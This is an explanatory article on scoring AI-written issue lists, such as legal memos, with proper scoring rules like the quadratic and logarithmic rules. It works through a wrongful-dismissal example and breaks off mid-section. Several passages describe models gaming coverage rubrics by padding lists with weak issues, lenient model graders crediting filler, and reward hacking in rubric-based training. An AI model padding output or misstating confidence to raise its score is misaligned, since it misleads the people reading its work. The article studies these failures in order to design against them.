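# Scoring lists of issues by their stated likelihood or materiality, using proper scoring rules

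## Issue lists, coverage grading and the proposal to rate each issue

An issue list is a set of separate points that the writer presents as relevant to the case, contract, patient or program under review. Lawyers write such lists about a client's dispute, doctors about what might explain a patient's symptoms, and programmers about a colleague's code. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write all of these, and developers score the lists to compare and train models. Most scoring schemes count how many of the right points appear, so a model can do well by listing nearly every issue it can generate. One remedy is to have the model state how likely each issue is to be relevant, or how much it matters, and then score those statements with a proper scoring rule, a kind of formula that originated in weather forecasting.

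Lawyers call the skill of identifying legal issues "issue-spotting". *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) gives Guha and colleagues' definition of an issue as either "a specific unanswered legal question posed by the facts" or an area of law that the facts implicate. *LexIssue* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 430 Chinese civil cases, gives the example of a buyer who sues for compensation over an allegedly defective freezer. The seller disputes whether the freezer was defective, whether the defect caused the loss, and whether the seller was at fault, so these are the three issues. Legal experts who read all the judgments found 1,303 disputed issues, about three per case and never more than seven. The task in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) was similar, using a consumer's complaint against a hotel and the hotel's written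 reply.

A doctor who sees a patient with sudden pain in the side might list a kidney stone, a kidney infection and, though much less likely, a leaking aorta. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) describes software audits that produced a list of 838 findings in code written in Rust, a programming language designed to rule out many memory errors. Scorers judged whether each bug was real, whether the finding repeated an earlier one, and whether the evidence supported the full claim.

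Professional readers want the few issues that matter, and want them first. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why in *Jones v. Barnes* (1983). After David Barnes was convicted of robbery, his appointed lawyer considered seven possible claims of error for the appeal and argued three, leaving out others that Barnes wanted. The Court held that the lawyer had no constitutional duty to press every non-frivolous issue. Chief Justice Burger quoted Justice Jackson, who had spent years hearing appeals: "Legal contentions, like the currency, depreciate through over-issue." Jackson wrote that a judge starts out receptive to the idea that a lower court erred, becomes less so as the alleged errors multiply, and begins to suspect that the advocate has no confidence in any of them. Burger added that time was short (oral argument often lasted 15 minutes) and that good arguments could get buried among weak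 ones.

Justice Blackmun, who agreed with the result, nevertheless thought that as a matter of ethics a lawyer should argue every non-frivolous claim the client insists on, and that a lawyer's refusal should not permanently bar a constitutional claim. A memo also differs from a brief because it has to inform a colleague rather than persuade a judge. The colleague may well want to hear about a long shot, provided the memo lists it last and presents it as a long shot.

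### What coverage grading pays for

Scoring an issue list first requires an answer key, the set of issues that the graders accept as relevant or material. A person or, now often, another model decides which listed issues match items in the key, and a coverage rubric gives points for each item matched. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, reports that legal benchmarks have converged since 2025 on rubrics that an expert writes for each task and a model applies.

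*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) builds a scheme of this sort from 24,406 Korean court judgments. A model reads the facts and predicts what the court ordered. It can earn up to ten points: five for the right order, two for coverage (mentioning the issues the court dealt with), and three for reaching the court's conclusions on them. The coverage points are split equally among the court's issues, so with four issues each mention earns half a point. The scheme deducts nothing for issues the court never touched, so an answer that mentions the four issues and thirty others earns the same two coverage points as one that mentions only the four.

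An invented case shows how this affects a writer who has not seen the answer key. An employer dismisses a warehouse supervisor a month after she complained about overtime pay, and a model drafts a memo for her lawyer. The model could raise six issues. Each has a true probability, meaning the chance that it is in the answer key given the information available to the model.

| Candidate issue | True probability | Expected hits if the list stops here |
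|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for the complaint | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Overtime pay still owing | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Breach of the staff handbook's dismissal procedure | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Validity of her non-compete clause | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Defamation in a job reference | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Privacy of her work e-mails | 0.05 | 2.25 |

The expected number of hits is the sum of the probabilities of the issues on the list, whether or not the issues are independent. Listing all six gives 2.25 expected hits, and listing the best three gives 2.0. Coverage grading therefore favors listing all six, although the last three add only 0.25 expected hits in total. The lawyer would have to read about twelve entries like those three, on average, to find one that counts. The short list contains one miss on average, compared with 3.75 in the long list.

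Pure coverage grading also gives the model no reason to stop at six issues, because an extra issue never lowers the score and raises the expected score whenever its probability is above zero. If the model can add twenty more issues with a probability of 0.02 each, they add 0.4 expected hits, the same as the handbook issue. Padding means adding weak issues to a list because some of them may earn points.

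Lenient matching further increases the advantage of padding a list. When Lee and colleagues compared model graders with licensed Korean lawyers, the model tended to credit issues that the lawyers did not, because it treated similar legal concepts as the same. A vaguely worded filler issue is therefore more likely to count as a hit than its substance warrants. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports on a related task, in which models reviewed answers that relied on a clause no longer in force. When any finding on a faulty answer counted as a catch, two models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma, had catch rates of 62% and 76%. When the finding had to name the clause and give the right reason, the rates fell to 33% and 24%, which reversed the order of the two models. The stricter rule is hard to apply, as the automatic scorer agreed with a human annotator on only 35 of 50 replies. Still, the drops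 of 29 and 52 points are large enough that a bare hit count looks unsafe as a measure of skill.

Rubric designers know about this problem. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi et al., 2026) lists nine ways a rubric can fail, including being "hackable". Its example is a rubric for a recommendation that gives five points for at least ten pros and five for at least ten cons, without checking for relevance or duplication. A coverage rubric is less crude, since an issue must match something in the key to count as a hit. But a writer who cannot see the key can still get more hits by guessing more often.

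### Why the simple repairs fall short

An obvious repair is to subtract points for bad content. The medical rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) do so. An item such as naming the most sensitive scan for a stone in the ureter carries a weight of up to 5, and a "pitfall" carries −1 or −2. But pitfalls cover only mistakes that the rubric's author foresaw, so the privacy issue in the memo would match none unless somebody had thought of it beforehand. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that it is far easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong. In the rubric collections it analyzes, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something. Models do not always respond by padding. In that paper's training runs, answers grew longer and made more incorrect claims, but a small model that Lee and colleagues trained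 on their ten-point score came to cover fewer issues.

Another approach relies on the grader not to reward padding. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instructs the grading model not to treat a longer list as better if its items are repetitive, generic, irrelevant, unsupported or inaccurate. That should catch the worst filler. It helps less with the non-compete clause, which is a reasonable issue to raise when someone loses a job but is unlikely to matter in this case. Nagl proposes testing any such grader before use by padding a real answer and checking that its score does not rise.

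Xie and colleagues also penalize extra issues. They score each list by F1, which combines the share of the key that appears in the list with the share of the list that is in the key. Putting the expected counts for the memo into the F1 formula gives roughly 0.55 for the six-issue list and 0.76 for the three-issue list, so the shorter list now scores higher. But F1 penalizes a wrong issue equally whether the writer presented it as central to the case or as a remote possibility. A model optimizing for F1 will drop the non-compete clause, and the lawyer won't be told about it in the one case in ten where it is in the key.

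### The proposal

Rating each issue lets a memo include an unlikely issue without presenting it as a strong one. The model rates every issue it lists, and the grader scores the rating as well as checking whether the issue matches the answer key. A relevance probability is the model's stated chance that a listed issue is in the answer key. A materiality rating is its stated measure of how much the issue matters, given as a number or a grade such as low, medium or high. A claim for two hours of overtime could be almost certain to arise and still have a low materiality rating.

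With relevance probabilities, a model loses few points for listing a weak issue if it marks the issue as weak. For example, if the non-compete clause is not in the key, the model loses very little for listing it at 0.1 but much more for listing it at 0.9. (The size of the loss depends on the formula for scoring an issue, which the next section derives.) The lawyer can also sort the list by the ratings and stop reading where she likes. Both benefits depend on honest ratings, and a model that could score higher by overstating every rating would soon do so.

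### Scoring rules and calibration

A scoring rule awards points based on a stated probability and what then happened. Not every scoring rule encourages honesty. Suppose a weather forecaster thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 70 percent, and she receives points equal to the probability she gave to whatever happens. If she says 70 percent, she can expect 0.58 points on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If she says 100 percent, she can expect 0.70, so she does better by exaggerating. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) use "hedging" to mean stating something other than what one believes in order to improve a score.

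A proper scoring rule removes the temptation to misstate probabilities. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) calls a rule proper if the expected score is highest when the forecaster states the true probabilities. Under such a rule, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70 percent can't expect to score better by stating another number.

The idea comes from a dispute among meteorologists about how to check forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters had to choose between ignoring the verification system and "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out what will score well than what the weather will do. Padding an issue list is playing the system in the same sense. Brier proposed scoring probabilities by their squared distance from what happened, with lower scores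 better. Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 under this method, while forecasting 30 percent every time, which was how often it had rained, scored 0.42.

Calibration, a separate idea, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. Brier also checked calibration, using 85 forecasts. Even when the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, it rained no more than half the time, and he suggested that they adjust their scale.

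A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful, as Brier also saw. Someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains three days in ten, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a model could give each of the six issues in the memo their average probability, 0.375. Over many such memos, that figure would match the frequency of hits, but the lawyer still wouldn't know which issue to read first.

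### Which evidence is direct

No published study appears to score free-form legal issue lists in exactly this way, with a rating on every issue and a proper scoring rule applied to the ratings. The mathematics applies directly to the proposal, since it holds for any list that meets its assumptions. The studies by Xie and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues give direct evidence on how models find legal issues and how graders match them, but they do not test ratings. All the evidence on how people or models behave when their ratings are scored comes from similar settings, including exams in which candidates state their confidence and rules on how companies present risks to investors.

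*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) is probably the closest match in form to the proposal to rate each issue. In it, a model reports a number for each factor in a list, an audit measures how often changing that factor changes the model's output, and the score is the squared difference. The score is proper when the choice of what to audit does not depend on the model's report, but properness alone is not enough when it does. The same problem applies to issue lists, because the model determines which ratings are scored by choosing which issues to list.

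Other studies are less closely related. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), models reviewing code give probabilities for patches that the experimenters supply. In Damani and colleagues' training method, summarized in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model gives one answer and one confidence figure. It is rewarded for being right, less a penalty for the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome. A patch either passes its tests or fails, and an answer in Damani and colleagues' method either matches the reference or doesn't, but the memo's answer key comes from lawyers, who may disagree about whether the non-compete clause belongs in it.

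## The score a single rated issue earns

### From a reader's decision to a score

A rating helps the lawyer decide whether an issue deserves her time. Suppose that finding a real issue, meaning one in the answer key, is worth 2 points to her, and that looking into any issue takes effort worth 2t points. The number t is between 0 and 1, low for a lawyer with a free afternoon and high for one due in court in an hour. If she looks into an issue, she gains 2(1 − t) points if it is real and loses 2t points if it is false. If she skips it, she gets 0.

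If the true probability is q, looking into the issue earns her 2q − 2t points on average, so it is worth doing if q is at least t. Because she doesn't know q, she goes by the stated probability p and looks into the issue if p is at least t, her threshold for acting.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a grading scheme around such a threshold to stop models from guessing at questions they can't answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The prompt states both the threshold and the penalty, in a sentence that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident". A threshold of 0.5 makes the penalty 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) An answer with a chance q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q)t/(1 −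 t), which is positive only when q > t. Multiplying these points by 2(1 − t) gives the lawyer's gains and losses, so the best decision is the same under both schemes.

With a threshold of 0.5, a model writing the dismissal memo gets the highest expected score by listing only retaliation (0.9) and unpaid overtime (0.7). Adding the handbook issue, at 0.4, would lose 0.2 points on average. This list suits a lawyer whose own threshold is 0.5, but a colleague with more time would also want to read about the handbook. The model rarely has information about which of them will read the memo.

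Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by averaging the score over all thresholds. (They first tried showing the model a random threshold with each question, but the model trained poorly.) Their model states a confidence p along with its answer. The scorer treats the model as answering at every threshold up to p and declining at every threshold above p.

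For the memo, this amounts to imagining a crowd of lawyers whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. When the model rates the handbook issue at 0.4, the four in ten lawyers with thresholds below 0.4 look into it, and their thresholds average 0.2. On average, each of them gains 1.6 points if the issue is real and loses 0.4 if it is false. Averaged over the whole crowd, that is a gain of 0.64 points per lawyer or a loss of 0.16.

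The same reasoning works for any rating. A share p of the crowd acts on it, with an average threshold of p/2, so the scores are:

- for a real issue, p × 2(1 − p/2) = 2p − p²
- for a false issue, −p × 2(p/2) = −p²

An issue listed at p earns the quadratic score, 2py − p², where y is 1 if the issue is real and 0 if it is false. An unlisted issue scores 0, the same as an issue listed at 0.

Wu and colleagues reach the same formula with slightly different points: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining. Compared with declining, answering gains 2(1 − t) if the answer is right and loses 2t if it is wrong, as it does for the lawyer. The points for declining average zero across all thresholds. They rescaled the original penalty because t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. Averaging it without rescaling would still give a proper rule, but a false issue stated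 at 0.99 would lose about 3.6 points, while a real one could never earn more than 1. Under the quadratic score, the same false issue loses 0.98.

A forecast can be judged by the decisions it leads to. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, introduced a method that covers both proper scoring rules and comparisons of forecasters on simple two-way decisions. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains it with the example of Alice, who loses 1 point if she carries an umbrella in the rain, 2 if she carries one on a dry day, 4 if it rains and she has no umbrella, and nothing otherwise. She should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 2/5. Forecasts of 50 percent and 90 percent are equally good for this decision, because she takes the umbrella either way. A score based on a single threshold is therefore proper, but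 it gives a forecaster who believes 50 percent no reason to say 50 rather than 90. If Alice might face any threshold between 0 and 1, any difference between two forecasts can change what she does, so a forecaster can expect the best score only by reporting the probability they believe.

### Why an honest rating does best

An issue with true probability q and stated probability p has an expected score of

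q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

The term q² depends only on the issue. The rest of the expression subtracts the squared gap between the rating p and the true probability q, so the expected score is at most q², and it reaches q² only when p = q. Statisticians call a scoring rule "strictly proper" when stating the true probability is the only way to maximize the expected score.

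A weak issue with an honest rating earns almost nothing. A rating of 0.1 earns 0.01 points, and a rating of 0.02 earns 0.0004. Under coverage grading, twenty extra issues at 0.02 were worth as much as the handbook issue. With honest ratings, the quadratic score gives the twenty issues 0.008 points in total and the handbook issue 0.16.

The expected score also equals p(2q − p), so an issue loses points on average when its stated probability is more than twice the true one. The non-compete clause, with a true probability of 0.1, loses points on average if the model rates it above 0.2, and at 0.9 it loses 0.63. Overstating a strong issue does much less harm. If the true probability is above 0.5, no rating can make the expected score negative, because 2q is more than 1 and p is at most 1. Rating the overtime claim as certain lowers its expected score only from 0.49 to 0.40.

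Small errors lower the expected score very little. Stating the handbook issue at 0.3 or 0.5 instead of 0.4 lowers it by 0.01 points. Savage showed in 1971 that, for events that either happen or don't, only the quadratic rule penalizes errors in both directions equally (Bickel 2007, *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*). The drawback of such small penalties is that a model has a strong incentive not to state 0.9 for a 0.1 issue, but only a weak one to work out whether an issue is a 0.4 or a 0.5, and a few grading mistakes could easily outweigh that difference in score.

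The quadratic score also equals 1 for a real issue, or 0 for a false one, minus the Brier score. A real issue therefore earns 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², and a false one earns −p². Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) arrived at the formula this way in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

Scoring a list requires awarding the point for a hit. If the grader only subtracted the Brier score for each listed issue, an honest rating would lose q(1 − q) points on average, which is 0.24 for the handbook issue and 0.09 even for retaliation. The model would then score best by submitting an empty list. Properness guarantees that the model has no reason to misstate the probability of an issue it has listed, but whether the issue was worth listing depends on how its score compares with the zero for leaving it out.

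### The memo scored issue by issue

The table applies the quadratic score to the six issues in the dismissal memo. The middle columns are based on honest ratings, and the last column is based on the model rating every issue at 0.9.

| Issue | True probability | Honest, if real | Honest, if false | Honest, expected | Stated at 0.9, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
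| Overtime pay | 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Handbook procedure | 0.4 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| Non-compete clause | 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.63 |
| Defamation | 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.63 |
| E-mail privacy | 0.05 | 0.0975 | −0.0025 | 0.0025 | −0.72 |
| All six | | | | 1.48 | −0.81 |

With honest ratings, the full list has an expected score of 1.48, and the best three issues alone have 1.46. The model therefore loses nothing by including the three least likely issues, but they add only about 0.02 points, whereas under coverage grading they added 0.25 expected hits. Rating all six at 0.9 lowers the expected score to −0.81, which is worse than submitting an empty list.

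Rating every issue at the average probability, 0.375, gives an expected score of 0.84. The honest ratings score 0.64 points more, so the quadratic score rewards informative ratings as well as calibrated ones.

These are averages, so a single memo's score can differ. Suppose the key contains retaliation, overtime and the non-compete clause, which was unlikely to be there. The honest list then scores 1.92, and the list with everything at 0.9 scores 0.54. The second list would score higher if five or more of the six issues were in the key, which is unlikely with these probabilities.

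### The general form of a proper rule

Infinitely many other formulas also give an honest rating the highest expected score. Each has a curve that shows the expected score of an honest rating for every true probability q, which for the quadratic score is q². A model that believes q but states p has an expected score on the line tangent to the curve at p. If the curve is convex, meaning that it bends upward as q² does, it never falls below any of its tangent lines, so a dishonest rating can't beat an honest one. If G is the curve and G′ is its slope, a real issue scores G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and a false one scores G(p) − pG′(p). Setting G(p) = p² gives the quadratic score's 2p − p² and −p². Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event has this form. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation*, trace the result to McCarthy in 1956, for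 events with finitely many outcomes, and say that Hendrickson and Buehler extended it to continuous quantities. Savage gave a version in 1971 that he called "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, made it rigorous.

### The logarithmic rule

The best-known alternative is the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Levinstein shows that it comes from the same averaging over decisions, but with most of the weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. That weighting makes sense when small probabilities matter a great deal. In his example, a homeowner who puts the chance of a house fire at 1 percent will pay much more for insurance than one who puts it at 0.01 percent. Small probabilities also matter for some legal issues. A lawyer would want to hear about even a 1 or 2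 percent chance that a filing deadline had already passed.

Bickel favors the logarithmic rule for other reasons. When a question has several possible answers, the logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the correct one. It is also usually the rule least distorted by a forecaster's attitude to risk. Neither advantage matters much here. A listed issue has only two outcomes, so the quadratic and logarithmic rules always rank the ratings of one issue in the same order. And a model trained to maximize its average score has no reason to avoid risk.

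The choice of scoring rule may hardly matter when the set of questions is fixed. Bickel examined five years of a Stanford midterm on which 1,030 students gave probabilities to the four possible answers to each question. Ranking the students by total quadratic score gave almost the same order as ranking them by total logarithmic score, with a correlation of 0.991. Unlike the students, who were given a fixed set of questions, a model writing an issue list can leave out any issue.

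To see what difference that makes, replace the Brier score with the logarithmic penalty and keep the point for a hit. A real issue then scores 1 + ln p, and a false one scores ln(1 − p). With an honest rating the expected score is q − H(q), where

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

H is the issue's entropy in nats. It measures uncertainty, from 0 when the answer is certain to about 0.69 when the chances are even. The expected score is negative for every q between 0 and about 0.65, so an honest model loses points on average by listing an issue in that range.

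In the memo, the expected scores for honest ratings are 0.57 for retaliation, 0.09 for overtime, −0.27 for the handbook issue, −0.23 each for the non-compete clause and defamation, and −0.15 for e-mail privacy. The full list has an expected score of −0.21, compared with 0.66 for retaliation and overtime alone. A model trained on this score would learn to leave out the handbook issue, which has a 40 percent chance of being in the key. It would lose more points by listing an issue with a 20 percent chance (0.30) than one with a 2 percent chance (0.08), although the lawyer would much rather hear about the issue with a 20 percent chance.

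The logarithmic penalty also has no upper limit. A model loses 4.6 points for a false issue it stated at 0.99, 6.9 points at 0.999, and infinitely many if it called the issue certain. This is risky when graders make mistakes. If a model is right about an issue and rates it at 0.999, but the grader overlooks the match, that one error cancels the points from almost seven perfect hits. With the quadratic score, a model can lose at most 1 point on a single issue.

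### How much a hit must be worth

Damani and colleagues worked out when a reward of this kind encourages correct answers as well as honest confidence. They feared that a model might deliberately give an answer it knew to be wrong, state a confidence of zero, and so avoid any calibration penalty. Their theorem covers rewards of the form λy − S(p, y), where λ is the number of points for a correct answer and S is the penalty for the stated confidence. Stating the true probability is the best policy if S is proper. The model will then prefer answers that are more likely to be correct if, and only if,

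S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p from 0 to 1.

The left side is the extra penalty that a rating of p incurs when the answer is right instead of wrong. It is largest for low ratings, because giving a correct answer a 5 percent chance is a bad forecast.

The proof compares an answer with a slightly more promising one. Raising the chance of being right by one percentage point earns the model λ more in one case out of a hundred, and in that same case it pays S(p, 1) in place of S(p, 0). The model will also adjust its rating a little, but a tiny adjustment around the best rating makes practically no difference. The better answer therefore pays off as long as the change in penalty is no larger than λ. (Some signs in the printed proof are wrong, but the condition is right.)

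For the Brier score, the left side is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so one point per hit is enough. One point is also the minimum. At half a point per hit, an honestly rated issue with a true probability of 0.25 would lose 0.06 points on average. For the logarithmic penalty, the left side is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed number of points is enough. Awarding more points per hit reduces the problem. With five points, only issues with a probability below about 2 percent would lose points on average, though the penalty for a confident miss would still have no limit.

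Damani and colleagues considered a model that chooses one answer to a question, while the memo writer chooses whether to add an issue or leave it out for a score of 0. The same condition applies to both choices. The curve of expected scores for honest ratings is convex, and under either penalty it starts at 0 for an issue that is certainly irrelevant. If the curve starts out level or rising, it never falls below 0, so the writer can list any honestly rated issue without expecting to lose points. If it starts out falling, some honestly rated issues lose points on average.

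A designer who cares about small probabilities can still use a logarithmic rule by capping it. Wu and colleagues do this by ignoring thresholds very close to 0 or 1, counting more extreme ratings as equal to the cutoff, and scaling the result. With cutoffs at 0.01 and 0.99, scores run from −1 to 1, as they do under the quadratic rule. Before scaling, the formula is almost exactly 4.6 points for a hit minus the logarithmic penalty. When ratings cannot go below 0.01, 4.6 is also the smallest λ that meets Damani and colleagues' condition. Honestly rated issues no longer lose points, and the honest memo has an expected score of 1.73.

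But the capped rule deters bluffing less. Stating all six issues at 0.9 earns 0.33 points on average under the capped rule and −0.81 under the quadratic score. Much of the capped rule's weight lies on thresholds above 0.9, which a rating of 0.9 never reaches, so a false issue stated at 0.9 loses only 0.50 points instead of 0.81. Since padding is the main worry with issue lists, the quadratic score looks like the better default. The capped logarithmic rule is worth considering where missing an unlikely issue could be disastrous.

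## Scoring a whole list when the model chooses what to list

Under a proper scoring rule, a model does best by giving honest ratings to the issues it lists. But which issues it should list depends on how the grader combines the scores for individual issues into one score for the memo. With some methods, a model whose ratings are perfectly honest does best by submitting an empty memo. With another, it gains by adding fifty issues it knows are irrelevant.

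Forecasting tournaments mostly escape this difficulty by giving every contestant the same questions. The expected Brier penalty for stating p when the true probability is q is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is the uncertainty of the event itself, which adds to even a perfect forecaster's penalty. As *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains, this unavoidable part of the score is the same for everyone in a tournament, so it cancels out of any comparison between two contestants. A model writing a memo, however, chooses its own questions, so it can shrink the second term by listing issues that are easy to predict, whether or not the lawyer needs to know about them.

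The table compares five ways of scoring the dismissal memo, assuming every rating is honest. The last column adds fifty obviously irrelevant points, such as the color of the warehouse, each rated 0. An empty memo scores 0 under all four sums.

| Way of scoring the list | Retaliation only | Best three | All six | All six plus fifty non-issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of Brier penalties | −0.09 | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
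| Average quadratic score | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Sum of quadratic scores | 0.81 | 1.46 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| The same sum, less 0.02 per entry | 0.79 | 1.40 | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| Sum of gains over a rating of 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2.82 |

### Penalties and averages

A bare sum of Brier penalties favors an empty memo, and averaging the penalties instead doesn't help much. With averaging, the best of the six issues to list is e-mail privacy, because it is almost certainly irrelevant and so has the lowest expected penalty (0.0475). A list of obvious non-issues, each rated 0, would have a perfect average.

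Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved several results about this kind of selection on websites where people choose which questions to forecast. Suppose a forecaster wants a low average Brier score and her average so far is 0.09, which is 0.1 × 0.9. Their first theorem implies that she should answer only questions whose probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9, even if she knows every probability exactly. Since 0.09 is also 0.3², their second theorem implies that any honest forecast between 0.3 and 0.7 will worsen her average whichever way the event turns out. The handbook issue, at 0.4, is in that range, with a penalty of 0.36 if it is in the answer key and 0.16 if it isn't.

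Their third theorem extends the point to scores that compare a forecaster with the crowd. She should answer a question only if she expects to beat the crowd by more than she usually does. If the crowd puts an event at 5 percent and she knows that it won't happen, correcting the crowd improves on its score by only 0.0025 (the paper prints half that). The authors observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so a good forecaster would score better by skipping this question, even though she knows the answer.

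Averaging quadratic scores, which include the point for a hit, at least gets the model to list a strong issue. But adding another issue raises the average only if its q² is above the average so far. Retaliation has a q² of 0.81, and no other issue in the memo exceeds that, so the lawyer would not hear about the overtime claim, which has a 70 percent chance of being in the key.

Short lists also make averages noisy. When the forecasting platform Metaculus tried ranking its users by their average score against other forecasters, the people at the top had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky.

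Research on the factual accuracy of long answers has the same problem because its usual measure, precision, is an average: the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained one small model with five published methods and had each version write biographies. The version with the highest precision, 0.374, averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer, while the untrained model averaged 12 with a precision of 0.351. This shows that an average can rank nearly empty answers first, but it doesn't prove that rewarding an average causes brevity, because the terse version learned its one-word style from training on short questions.

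Empty answers are a further problem because they contain no claims to average over. On a second set of prompts, the same terse version had a precision of 0.101 when Amatya and colleagues counted answers without claims as zero, and 0.781 when they left them out. Anyone who averages scores over issue lists will also have to decide whether to count empty memos as zero or leave them out.

Training experiments give mixed evidence about how models respond to such rewards. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. A reward for the number of claims, relative to the original model's answers, made it write more again. But in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), training on precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points and increased the number of supported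 facts. The trained model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, apparently because some of the facts had little to do with the question.

The formula may explain why those answers didn't shrink. According to Amatya and colleagues, the reward divides the number of supported claims by the total number plus one, to avoid dividing by zero. A single supported claim therefore earns 1/2, and ten out of ten earn 10/11, so longer answers score higher at the same precision. Adding one to the divisor in the memo's average would give 0.41 for retaliation alone, 0.43 for retaliation and overtime, and 0.37 for the best three. The highest-scoring list would then have two issues instead of one, which is little reason to keep the average.

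A designer can also fix the length of the list. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) ask the model for a set number of distinct answers, each with a confidence, and reward the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty. This suits a task such as naming three possible diagnoses. The number of disputed issues varies more across legal cases (some of Xie and colleagues' judgments had seven), so a fixed length would force the model to pad the list in a simple case and omit issues in a complicated one.

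### Adding up quadratic scores

To address skipping, Sempere and Lawsen suggest either requiring a forecast on every question or scoring each skipped question as if the forecaster had copied the crowd. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, combines similar measures. According to *The copier line*, a model needs 95% coverage to appear on the leaderboard, and the benchmark counts missing forecasts as 0.5.

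A grader can't fill in an issue list at 0.5, because the number of things a memo fails to mention has no limit and nearly all of them are irrelevant. Zero is a far better default, and the sum of quadratic scores already uses it. Each issue's score is its point for a hit, if any, minus its Brier penalty. Adding this up over every conceivable issue, with unlisted ones counted at p = 0, gives

(number of issues in the answer key) − (total Brier penalty over all conceivable issues).

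The model can't change the first number, so it can raise its score only by reducing the total penalty. Leaving an issue out doesn't remove it from that total. If an omitted issue is in the key, it incurs the full penalty of 1, which cancels its point. The model therefore has no incentive to stop after retaliation or to submit an empty list.

The model also has no reason to stop adding issues. Every honestly rated issue with some chance of being in the key adds q² to the expected score. A filler rated 0.02 adds only 0.0004, so it would take 400 of them to match the handbook issue. But a model can easily write 400 fillers, and they would make the rest of the memo hard to find unless the lawyer sorted it first.

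### Charging for the reader's time

The simplest remedy is to deduct a fixed amount c for every listed issue, to account for the time each reader spends on an entry before deciding whether to look into it. An honest entry then earns q² − c on average, which is positive only when q is above the square root of c. With c at 0.02, the cutoff is about 0.14. The non-compete clause and the defamation issue would each lose 0.01 points on average, and e-mail privacy would lose 0.0175, so the last three issues drop off the list.

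The deduction doesn't depend on the rating, so it leaves the incentive for honesty alone. A model can't rescue the non-compete clause by rating it at 0.3, because overstating it only lowers an expected score that was already negative. The cutoff also makes c easy to set. A supervisor who wants to see everything with at least a 5 percent chance squares 0.05 and charges 0.0025, while one who only cares about issues above 30 percent charges 0.09. (These cutoffs assume that graders don't credit filler by mistake.)

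The result resembles the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' grading scheme, except that ratings above the cutoff still affect the score. Like that scheme, it can remove the unlikely issues that ratings were meant to keep in the memo, as a charge of 0.02 does here. A charge of 0.005 seems a better compromise because it puts the cutoff at 0.07, which keeps the non-compete clause and defamation and drops only e-mail privacy.

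### Measuring against a base rate

Another option is to reward improvement on a base rate b, the share of candidate issues that usually turn out to matter. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a score of this type, which compares each prediction with a fixed "chance" baseline. On an issue list, an entry would earn the Brier penalty for stating b minus the penalty for stating p, which averages (q − b)² when the rating is honest.

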